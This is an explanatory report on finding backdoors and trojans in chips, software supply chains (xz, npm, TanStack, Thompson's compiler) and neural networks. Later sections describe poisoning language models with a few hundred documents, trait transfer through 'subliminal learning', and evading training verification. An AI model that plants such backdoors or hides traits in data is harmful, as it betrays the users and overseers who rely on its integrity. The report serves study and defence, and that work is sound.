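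The researchers extracted a secret key by analysing the chip's power use. According to the announcement reproduced in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012), anyone with this key could disable or reprogram the chip, even if the owner had locked it. The researchers later said that the same key worked on all ProASIC3 chips and on three related product lines.

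An early draft of Skorobogatov and Woods's paper became public by accident, and stories spread that a Chinese manufacturer had planted the backdoor. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he and Woods had never said this. But their announcement had encouraged this interpretation by describing an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

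Microsemi denied designing any feature that would bypass its customers' security, as eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reported. The company said that the key could give access only to an internal test facility, which nobody could enter on a customer's chip without the customer's passcode. The researchers replied that they could extract the passcode too, and that it protected the backdoor only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which Microsemi didn't tell customers about.

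Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed the function was the factory test interface. Both sides therefore agreed that a hidden function existed but disagreed about how well the chip protected it. Another researcher, whom Schneier quotes, thought Microsemi regarded the function as a debugging feature and suggested that it might have come with a circuit block Actel bought from another company. This researcher thought it very unlikely that the factory had added anything so complex.

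By that account, the ProASIC3 contained no trojan, although an intruder with the key would have had the same access as if it did. Inspectors can find a hidden function but may not be able to tell from the circuit alone why someone put it there.

### The Bloomberg report

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro, and that the servers had reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. The alleged implant was an extra component on a circuit board, not a trojan inside an existing chip. Bloomberg said Amazon first detected the implant in 2015, according to EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018).

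Apple, Amazon and Supermicro disputed Bloomberg's story. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies' accounts. In *Krebs responses to questions for the record*, Krebs told the Senate in writing that the department had no evidence to support Bloomberg's claims.

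Supermicro also hired an outside firm to look for the implant. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites an unnamed source who identified the firm as Nardello. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) said the firm tested a representative sample of boards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. The accused company commissioned this review, and a sample can't rule out a few altered boards, but the result counts against widespread tampering.

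Bloomberg still stood by its story at the end of November. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called it plausible but didn't believe it. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on many motherboards, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He also thought attackers had easier and less conspicuous ways to get into networking equipment.

### Why confirmed cases are scarce

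Hardware trojans may be rare. An attacker who can get in through software has little reason to pay for a malicious circuit that nobody can update after manufacture. Inspectors may also have examined too few chips to find trojans, or used methods that often miss them. Those who do find one may keep quiet to protect a company's reputation or an intelligence operation.

The public record is better evidence against crude, large-scale tampering than against targeted attacks. Thousands of people can open a popular server and photograph the board, so crude tampering on a large scale would probably have come to light, but a few altered chips sent to one chosen customer could easily escape notice.

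To estimate how common trojans are, researchers would need to know how many commercial chips inspectors have examined, how they chose them and what share of trojans their methods would have caught. Nobody seems to have published this information. The detectors are also hard to judge because, without confirmed cases, nobody can check whether the benchmark trojans in Trust-Hub resemble those a capable attacker would build. A detector that finds 98% of the benchmark trojans might therefore find far fewer real ones.

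## How often do reviewers and scanners find malicious code?

Unlike hardware trojans, malicious code has a long public record of confirmed cases. Security firms often find it in npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. These finds don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the firms have missed. To measure one, researchers have to test reviewers on code whose flaws the researchers already know.

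### Reviewers and undisguised flaws

In an experiment reported in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored well partly because they were more willing to flag code they were unsure about.

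Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied reviewers who didn't know that the experiment was about security. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' holidays. Each participant received one of two versions, chosen at random:

- In one version, the program copied whatever a user typed as an employee ID straight into a database query. An intruder could type part of a database command instead, a textbook flaw called SQL injection.
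- In the other, employees could buy extra days of holiday, but the program didn't check that the number of days was positive. An employee who "bought" a negative number would receive money.

Reviewers could see all the code they needed to spot either flaw, but they found the textbook one much more often. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many who had missed it at first then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) never did.

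In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) divided 150 participants into four groups and varied their instructions. The code disclosed sensitive information in an error message and used an outdated cryptographic algorithm. The first group received no special instructions, and the second was asked to focus on security. The third and fourth were also asked to focus on security, but the third received a general checklist and the fourth a short one tailored to the flaws in that code.

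Participants who were asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist made a significant further difference, even though the people who wrote the tailored one already knew which vulnerabilities the code contained. But the experiment had only about 37 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Everyday reviewers are rarely asked to look for security flaws, and they don't seem to do so unprompted. In their first paper, Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

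All the flaws in these experiments were common mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise. An attacker can choose whatever reviewers find hardest to spot, so reviewers would probably do worse against malicious code.

### More reviewers, more code

Having several people review the same change helps less than one might expect, because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the average reviewer finds half of all flaws. If reviewers' misses were independent, five reviewers would all miss a given flaw only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. But suppose half the flaws are easy and 90% of reviewers find each one, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. The average is still 50%, but all five reviewers would miss a flaw about 30% of the time, and it would almost always be a hard one. An attacker who plants only hard flaws would get each one past all five reviewers 59% of the time.

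*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, such as a call to an unsafe function, than flaws that required them to run the code or understand a larger part of the system, such as how it manages logins.

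These figures don't mean that reviewers caught 58% of the flaws. Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 security-related keywords and reading the matches. They found the unsuccessful ones by tracing flaws that developers later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to find what distinguished the two groups. Given one review of each kind, the model correctly identified which was which about 91% of the time. Reviewers were more likely to catch the flaw when the review took longer or when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. They were more likely to miss it when the change affected many directories.

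More surprisingly, so were reviews by developers who had done many reviews before. These developers may have had too much to review, or they may have been given the most difficult changes. The study doesn't show which.

The review workload was large. Chromium OS had more than 41.7 million lines of code, and developers submitted 404,878 changes for review over eight years, or almost 140 a day. Someone who read 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 104 years to read the whole system once, ignoring any changes made in the meantime.

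Some malicious code never reaches a reviewer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that on 1 June 2026 an attacker bypassed code review and compromised at least 32 npm packages published under a Red Hat name.

### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor got into a project whose code and review process were public. xz is a compression library that many other programs use, but for years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan took advantage of this.

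Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements in October 2021. From April 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow, and some urged him to hand over to a new maintainer. These accounts were probably fakes created to pressure him. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan first published a release. That month Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software.

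Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. The first was malicious machine code, hidden in files supposedly for testing how xz handles compressed data. Compression libraries often include such files, and reviewers can't read them like source code. The second was an altered build script that inserted the code when Linux distributors built their packages. Tan left this script out of the public repository, where people review changes, and included it only in the release archive that distributors downloaded. Release archives often contain files that aren't in the repository, so the script didn't stand out.

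A reviewer could therefore have read every line of source code in the repository without finding the script that installed the backdoor. Reviewers assumed that the release archive matched the repository, but nobody had checked. One response is reproducible builds, which let other people confirm that a program was built from its published source.

On several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins through SSH loads part of xz. The backdoor's trigger was a hidden command that the attacker sent at the start of an SSH session. Its payload let the attacker run any command on the computer without logging in.

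An automated tool nearly exposed the backdoor within days. On 4 March, Red Hat's systems began reporting errors from Valgrind, which checks running programs for memory problems. The errors came from the function through which the backdoor started. The attacker, Tan, was also the maintainer who explained the errors. Tan published a misleading "fix", then replaced the hidden files with a version that avoided the errors.

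Later that month, the developer Andres Freund investigated why SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day, 34 days after the first release that contained it. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated Linux distribution. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024) says Freund probably caught it before anyone could exploit it.

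Freund found the hidden component without knowing its trigger. He noticed a side effect, as chip inspectors do when they measure power and delay. A trojan may not slow a neural network down, because changing the values of existing weights adds no calculations.

### What an accidental discovery implies

Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, so we can infer little from his discovery about how many others exist. If there are N similar backdoors and each has a probability d of being found by accident, we would expect N × d discoveries. We would therefore expect one discovery from two backdoors with a 50% chance each, but also from 20 backdoors with a 5% chance each. The probability of exactly one discovery is 50% in the first case and 38% in the second, so finding one is only weak evidence for the first case over the second.

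Backdoors that people find by accident are also likely to be clumsier than the ones they miss. Freund, for example, found the xz backdoor while investigating the login delay it caused.

LWN thinks an attacker this sophisticated has very likely made other attempts, using different identities and methods. But it notes that few attempts to plant a backdoor like this in core open-source projects are known. One explanation it offers is that capable attackers could usually find an existing vulnerability to exploit instead of spending years on a plan that might expose them.

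LWN also argues that luck wasn't the only factor, because open-source software lets people investigate strange behaviour, and this allowed Freund to trace the delay to its cause. Someone who noticed the same delay in a closed product would have had only the compiled program to examine.

### AI systems and compiled programs

Compilation turns source code into processor instructions and removes most of the original names and structure, so a specialist may need a long time to work out what the program does. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) introduces BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can do this work.

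The researchers added backdoors to several open-source programs, mostly network servers, and compiled them. They then gave an AI system the compiled program, without its source code, and standard tools for analysing it. In most tasks, the AI had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and locate the function responsible. The researchers hadn't made much effort to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled human could find them relatively easily.

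In the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37%. On clean programs, the models falsely reported backdoors or other problems 28% of the time.

In one successful case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found none. It then listed the operating system functions that the program's 26 libraries used, which showed that one library could run system commands. It traced this ability to a function that ran any command an attacker put in a particular part of a web request. The function's original name, which a careful attacker would have made less revealing, had survived compilation and included the words "debug header". The model flagged this as very suspicious in a function that could run commands.

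Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that should have been just as easy to find. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that helps manage computer networks. If a message from the network contained a certain option, the program ran the contents of that option as a system command. The model found the right function and the instruction that ran the command. But dnsmasq also has a legitimate feature that runs scripts, and the model mistook the instruction for part of it. It never checked where the command came from, so it didn't discover that anyone able to send the message could choose the command. The model then moved on and didn't return to this function.

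In this case, the model found the relevant code but misinterpreted it. The share of functions a model has examined would therefore overstate how thorough its audit was. Interpretation could be harder still in a neural network, whose weights give an inspector no short list of places to check first. In a program, an inspector can start with the few functions that call the operating system, because a program usually has to make such a call to run a command.

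Some false alarms came from factual errors. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run the value of a cache setting as a system command. The source code showed that the server treated the value as a number and never ran it.

Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because most software is clean. At a false-alarm rate of 28%, a scan of 100,000 clean programs would produce 28,000 false alarms, compared with at most one at the rate they want. False reports already take up reviewers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, recently stopped paying for bug reports, partly because they were getting so many worthless AI-generated ones.

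Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, also includes some later models. In the scores below, the best detection rate is still 49%, but models can reach a similar rate with fewer false alarms.

| Model | Backdoor tasks solved | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning setting | 46% | 0% |

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, greatly affected how many tasks the models solved. GPT-5.2-Codex solved only 9% of the tasks at its standard setting. GPT-5.4 solved 2% at its standard setting and 18% at its highest. An auditor who tried only the standard setting would have badly underestimated what these models could find.

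The 0% false-alarm rate is promising, but it comes from a small set of tasks. BinaryAudit has only 33, and some of those test other skills. By the rule of three, testers would need to check about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.001%.

The detection rates are also hard to apply to today's AI systems and to real attacks. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the table, and these may do better. But the benchmark excludes Go programs because the free analysis tools couldn't handle them, and a real attacker would try harder to hide the backdoor.

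### Packages that last for hours or years

Security firms sometimes find malicious packages quickly. In June 2022, Mend flagged two malicious npm packages, and npm removed them within three hours of publication. Checkmarx, another security firm, says malicious packages often last only days.

Malicious code can do harm even in a short time. In April 2026, attackers hijacked an npm package from Bitwarden, the password manager company. McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, counted 334 downloads in 93 minutes. The attackers got in through KICS, Checkmarx's security scanner. They had tampered with copies of it, and an automated updater at Bitwarden fetched one.

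Other malicious packages survive much longer. Checkmarx describes one that stayed on npm for about a year while it stole data and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. It looked legitimate and received regular updates. The malicious code didn't run on installation, only when someone used the package in particular ways.

In October 2026, researchers disclosed MALFEX, an npm malware campaign running since August 2023. According to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026), it appears to be the work of one person, who published 12 packages, eight of them malicious. Most of the eight could install programs that steal passwords or give an attacker control of a Windows computer. Three were still available when the report appeared on 7 October.

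One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It had been on npm since July 2024 and offered a working tool for drawing pictures out of text characters. Choosing one particular font triggered a hidden routine that downloaded and ran another program. Someone who tested the tool with other fonts would have seen nothing wrong. But the package's installation script selected that font, so the trigger wasn't rare in practice. Anyone monitoring an installation closely could have noticed the download.

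Another package, function-color, contained no malicious code of its own but listed function-flag as a dependency, so npm installed both. A scanner that examined only function-color would have found nothing malicious.

Scanners that rely on lists of known threats can recognise a malicious package only after someone else has found it, so they would also have missed much of the campaign. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that OSV, a public database of security warnings, had no entry for function-flag or function-color when researchers last checked. Its entry for a third package covered only two of the four malicious versions.

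Popularity may explain part of the difference in how long packages last, because a package with fewer users has fewer people to notice a problem. People downloaded function-flag about 46 times a day on average, so it took about a week to reach the 334 downloads that the hijacked Bitwarden package reached in 93 minutes. A company that depends on an obscure package is still at risk, since an attacker with a specific target doesn't need many downloads.

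Typical removal times can also be misleading, because they leave out packages that nobody has found. Suppose attackers publish 100 malicious packages, of which 90 are removed after two days and ten after two years. After a week, researchers would know of only the 90 and could report that all of them were removed within two days. But the other ten would account for about 98% of the total time that malicious packages were available to download.

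## Can a trusted build process replace inspection of the product?

Inspectors who can't reliably find a trojan in a finished product could check how it was made instead. If they trust the source code and every step that turned it into a program, they might not need to examine the program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why source code alone can't justify that trust.

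### Thompson's compiler

Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) discusses the compiler for the programming language C. The compiler is itself written in C, so programmers make each new version by compiling its source code with the old version.

A compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson's example is \v, C's notation for the vertical tab, a control character. At first, the compiler's source has to state that \v means character number 11. Once a compiler built from that source is in use, a programmer can replace the number in the source with \v itself, and the existing compiler will translate it to 11. From then on, the number exists only in the compiled program, and each new version gets it from the one that compiled it.

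Thompson hid a trojan in the same way. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second trigger. When the altered compiler compiled its own source, it put both alterations back in. He could then compile the altered source once, install the result and restore the original source. Every compiler later built from the clean source would still contain the trojan.

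*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and that nobody detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, a tool for reading compiled programs, to hide the trojan.

Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves, however carefully they check the source. He used the compiler as an example, but the same kind of trojan could be in any program that handles other programs, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

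### Diverse double-compiling

Recompiling a corrupt compiler from clean source doesn't help, because the corrupt compiler does the recompiling. Diverse double-compiling addresses this by using a second compiler as a check. Henry Spencer outlined the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) worked it out in detail and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

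Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is the source code that its developers say they built it from, and T is an unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the developers used A's own source to build the compiler that produced A. The inspector then does the following:

1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, some part of the build is out of the inspector's control, and the final comparison would fail for that reason alone. A corrupt compiler can pass this check.
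2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. B contains different instructions from A, because T translates code in its own way. But if S really is A's source, B and A should do the same job.
3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A contains nothing that isn't in S, then A and C both come from compilers that do the same job on the same source, so they should be identical. If A contains Thompson's trojan, C won't, because A wasn't used to make C, and the comparison will show a difference. If a different compiler produced A, perhaps an older version, the inspector uses that compiler's source in step 2.

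T can be slow or even contain a trojan of its own, provided that it doesn't react to S by inserting the same trojan as A. An inspector could choose a T older than A, since its developers couldn't have known what A would look like, or repeat the test with several compilers. T also has to support the parts of the language that S uses, and the inspector has to keep the build settings the same. The compiler that S describes has to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input.

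Two compilers might share a fault, just as code reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which programmers wrote separate versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. He accepts that two compilers could share a bug, which his method would miss. But a trojan that copies itself into new compilers takes skilled, deliberate work, so it is very unlikely to appear in both by accident. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection.

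Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that contained a deliberate trojan.

A match shows only that the source code S accurately describes the compiled program A. If S contains a trojan, A will contain it too, so someone still has to read S. Wheeler considers this a large improvement, because source code is usually far easier to review than a compiled program. But reading only the latest source may not be enough. An attacker could add a self-copying trojan to the source of one release and delete it from the next. The compiled program would keep the trojan, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test on every release.

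### Reproducible builds

Most people download software packages that someone else has compiled, and they have no easy way to tell whether a package matches its published source. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the package bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the package and check for differences.

Packages usually fail this test for mundane reasons, such as a file that records the build time or folder. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports the share of packages that volunteers could reproduce in the Linux distribution Debian. On standard PC processors, it was 97.2% for the next release, then still in development, and 95.6% for the release called trixie. The share was only 82.7% for trixie's security updates, but 15 source packages accounted for all the failures. A trojan could hide among the harmless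 differences, although a failure isn't evidence of one.

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software would now keep out of the next release any new packages that could not be reproduced and any existing packages that stopped being reproducible.

Reproducible builds benefit users only if somebody rebuilds the packages. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that users also need package managers that warn them about a mismatch or block the package, and that very few independent verifiers exist. Levsen knew of five or six services that rebuild Debian packages and urged his audience to set up more so that nobody would have to rely on his.

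Reproducible builds are good at revealing tampering on one build machine. They don't solve Thompson's problem, because people who rebuild a package in the same environment use the same compiler, and if that compiler is corrupt, they will all get the same corrupt package. They also don't help when the trojan is among the inputs. Anyone who rebuilt xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive contained the altered build script.

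### The TanStack compromise

Checking a package's provenance takes less work than rebuilding it. The build service signs a statement, called an attestation, that records which service built the package, from which source repository and with which build instructions. An impostor who uploads a fake package from another computer can't produce an attestation that names the real repository.

In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid attestations. Their target was TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm within about six minutes. Each one stole passwords and access keys when installed, then used any npm access it found to spread to other packages.

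A configuration mistake let code from an outside contributor run with the project's permissions and alter stored files that the official release process later reused. The attackers' code then ran inside that process, where it could take a temporary credential and publish packages under TanStack's name. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, build service and publishing instructions. The attackers hadn't forged the attestations or changed the instructions.

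A researcher at the security company StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News, said that the packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) agrees that the signatures were valid but says that npm's attestations meet only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't alter another's stored files or reach the signing credentials. TanStack's build process lacked this isolation, and SLSA says that a build service with it would have blocked the attack.

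SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but the distinction between levels matters. The signature was valid at either level, so a user who checked only the signature could not have told whether the build was isolated. A stricter check that the package came from the expected repository and build service would also have passed.

Other evidence did point to a problem. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests had caught something, but by then the packages were already on npm. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes. An independent rebuild on separate machines would also have produced packages that differed from the published ones, if TanStack's builds were reproducible.

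Even with better isolation, a malicious package could still have valid provenance. Provenance shows which process made a package, and a secure process will build whatever source code it receives. If a developer had put the login trojan's extra line in the source, the build service would still sign the resulting program. In a later wave of the same campaign, the malware could obtain genuine signatures for the packages it infected. The security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that such an attestation "does not prove the build was authorized."

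### What is the source code of a neural network?

For a neural network, the closest equivalent of source code is everything that goes into training, including the data, the training program, its settings and the random starting weights. Training corresponds to compiling, and the finished weights correspond to the compiled program.

After Wheeler's method has shown that a program matches its source, someone still has to read the source to look for a trojan. In a login routine, for example, they can see the line that skips the password check. The comparison between source code and training data fails at this step, because someone who reads the data sees examples and has to guess what a network would learn from all of them together.

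Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that such a guess can be badly wrong. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a "student" on the remaining lists. The student was a copy of the original model without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

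Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In another experiment, the teacher had been trained to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. The researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with none for the original model. Language models asked to find the traits in the data couldn't do so reliably.

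The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and it mostly disappeared when they didn't. The researchers also explained a simple case mathematically. If the two networks start with the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't push the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever the inputs are about. The numbers presumably carry a pattern that affects only a network with nearly the same weights.

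Developers often train new models on text generated by older ones. If both share a base model, a trait could pass from the older model to the new one without leaving any sign that a reader could find in the data, much as Thompson's trojan passed between compilers. Because this depends on a shared base model, generating the data with an unrelated model should prevent it, a defence similar to Wheeler's. However, openly harmful examples in the data could still teach the new model bad behaviour.

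### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also put a trojan in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether this becomes harder as models grow. Larger models train on more text, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it.

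Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words. One hundred such documents didn't reliably produce a trojan, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 6,000 years to read all of that model's training data.

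In these experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. This behaviour is easy to measure and causes little harm, and a filter for nonsense would probably catch many of the poisoned documents. In smaller experiments, the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But it remains unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a subtler behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, or for much larger models.

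In this case the trojan was in the training data, the model's equivalent of source code. An accurate attestation of every file in that data would have listed the 250 poisoned documents among millions of harmless ones.

### Verifying a training run

Even so, verifying how a developer trained a model is worthwhile. A verified record could show that the weights came from the stated data and program, and that nobody edited them afterwards or secretly trained the model on other data. If investigators later found a trojan, they would also know from the record where to look.

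Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer regularly saves the weights during training and records which data was used between saves. A verifier picks some of these stretches, repeats the training from the saved weights and checks whether the result is close to the next save. This saves a lot of computing, but a verifier who repeats a random 5% of the stretches has only a 5% chance of catching tampering confined to a single stretch.

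The result has to be "close" rather than identical because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a calculator that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds 100, it rounds to 101. Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in training, split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so two runs with the same data and starting weights can end up with different weights.

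A verifier therefore has to allow some difference, and an attacker can exploit that allowance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, fabricated training records that passed the check without doing the training the records described.

Training can be reproduced exactly at a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with extra digits, round the results at set points and record which way it rounded borderline cases. The verifier used this record to round the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of graphics processor, but the larger of the two models tested, GPT-2, had only 117 million weights. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a training run for one of today's largest models, even if the arithmetic were predictable.

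A second, different training run cannot serve the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler. His comparison works because source code specifies what a program should do, so two versions compiled from the same source should do the same job whichever compilers produced them. Training data specifies a network's behavior much less completely. Two networks that start from different random weights can both learn the task well and still disagree on unusual inputs, so a difference between them is not evidence of tampering.

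Repeating the run exactly avoids this problem, but it also repeats every mistake. Nobody tampered with the data or training of the network that learned to label any aerial photograph with a soccer field as a school. A perfect verifier would therefore repeat the run, get identical weights and confirm that the record was accurate, even though the new copy would also mislabel the military base.

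## How often do detectors find trojans planted in neural networks?

People who download a trained network usually have neither its training data nor a verified record of its training, so they can only inspect the network itself. Most of the evidence on how well this finds trojans comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme whose test rounds ran from 2020 to 2024. The best detectors often scored close to perfect, but a detector that did well in one round could do little better than guessing in another, even on the same kind of task.

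### How TrojAI tested detectors

Reese and colleagues list 27 sets of models from the programme. The first contained image classifiers. Later sets added text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, agents trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and, from April 2024, large language models. For most detection rounds, the testers divided the models into three groups. They published one group with labels so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the other two secret.

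The teams submitted software, which ran on the testers' computers without internet access or human help. For each suspect model, the software returned a probability that the model contained a trojan. A team could resubmit about twice a day and keep whatever changes raised its score, so it could gradually fit a detector to secret models it had never seen. The testers used the third group to check for this. In later rounds they published fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned, to test whether detectors could adapt to an unfamiliar design.

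The triggers became harder to find too. Early ones were coloured polygons pasted onto pictures of traffic signs. Some later ones worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make the network miss an object. For example, one network detected every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it.

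False alarms were a major problem throughout. Detectors flagged badly trained networks, and could also flag a clean network that happened to be fooled by a pattern nobody had trained it to respond to. The testers therefore tried to build accurate models that were hard to fool, and set aside more than 28,000 others that were surplus or missed the accuracy criteria. Models on the open market haven't gone through this selection, so false alarms may be more common among them.

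At first, the testers scored each answer by its cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that was certain and wrong received an infinite penalty, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

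A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.965 can catch 90% of trojaned models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. When half the models contain trojans, as in TrojAI, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 contained a trojan, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

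### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis resembles the classifiers that chip inspectors train on netlists. Researchers take many networks that they know to be clean or trojaned, summarise the weights in each layer with figures such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. To check a new network, they give the classifier the same figures. They never have to run the network, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is.

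A team at the University of California, San Diego, worked out why some trojans leave a trace in a network's weights. If a trigger can make the network classify any picture as a "speed limit" sign, a much wider range of internal activity has to lead to that class than to the others. In many common designs, the final-layer weights for that class then have an unusually large sum. An inspector can add up the weights for each class and test whether one sum is an outlier. This reasoning applies only to triggers that work on every class of input.

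Another team used the weights themselves instead of summary figures. Where possible, it first subtracted the weights of a reference model. If a suspect model was fine-tuned from a public one, subtracting the public model's weights leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. In a question-answering round, subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

The table compares the two approaches with the best result from any other method. All figures are ROC-AUC scores reported by the teams that built the detectors.

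| Round | Task | Summary figures | Weights themselves | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
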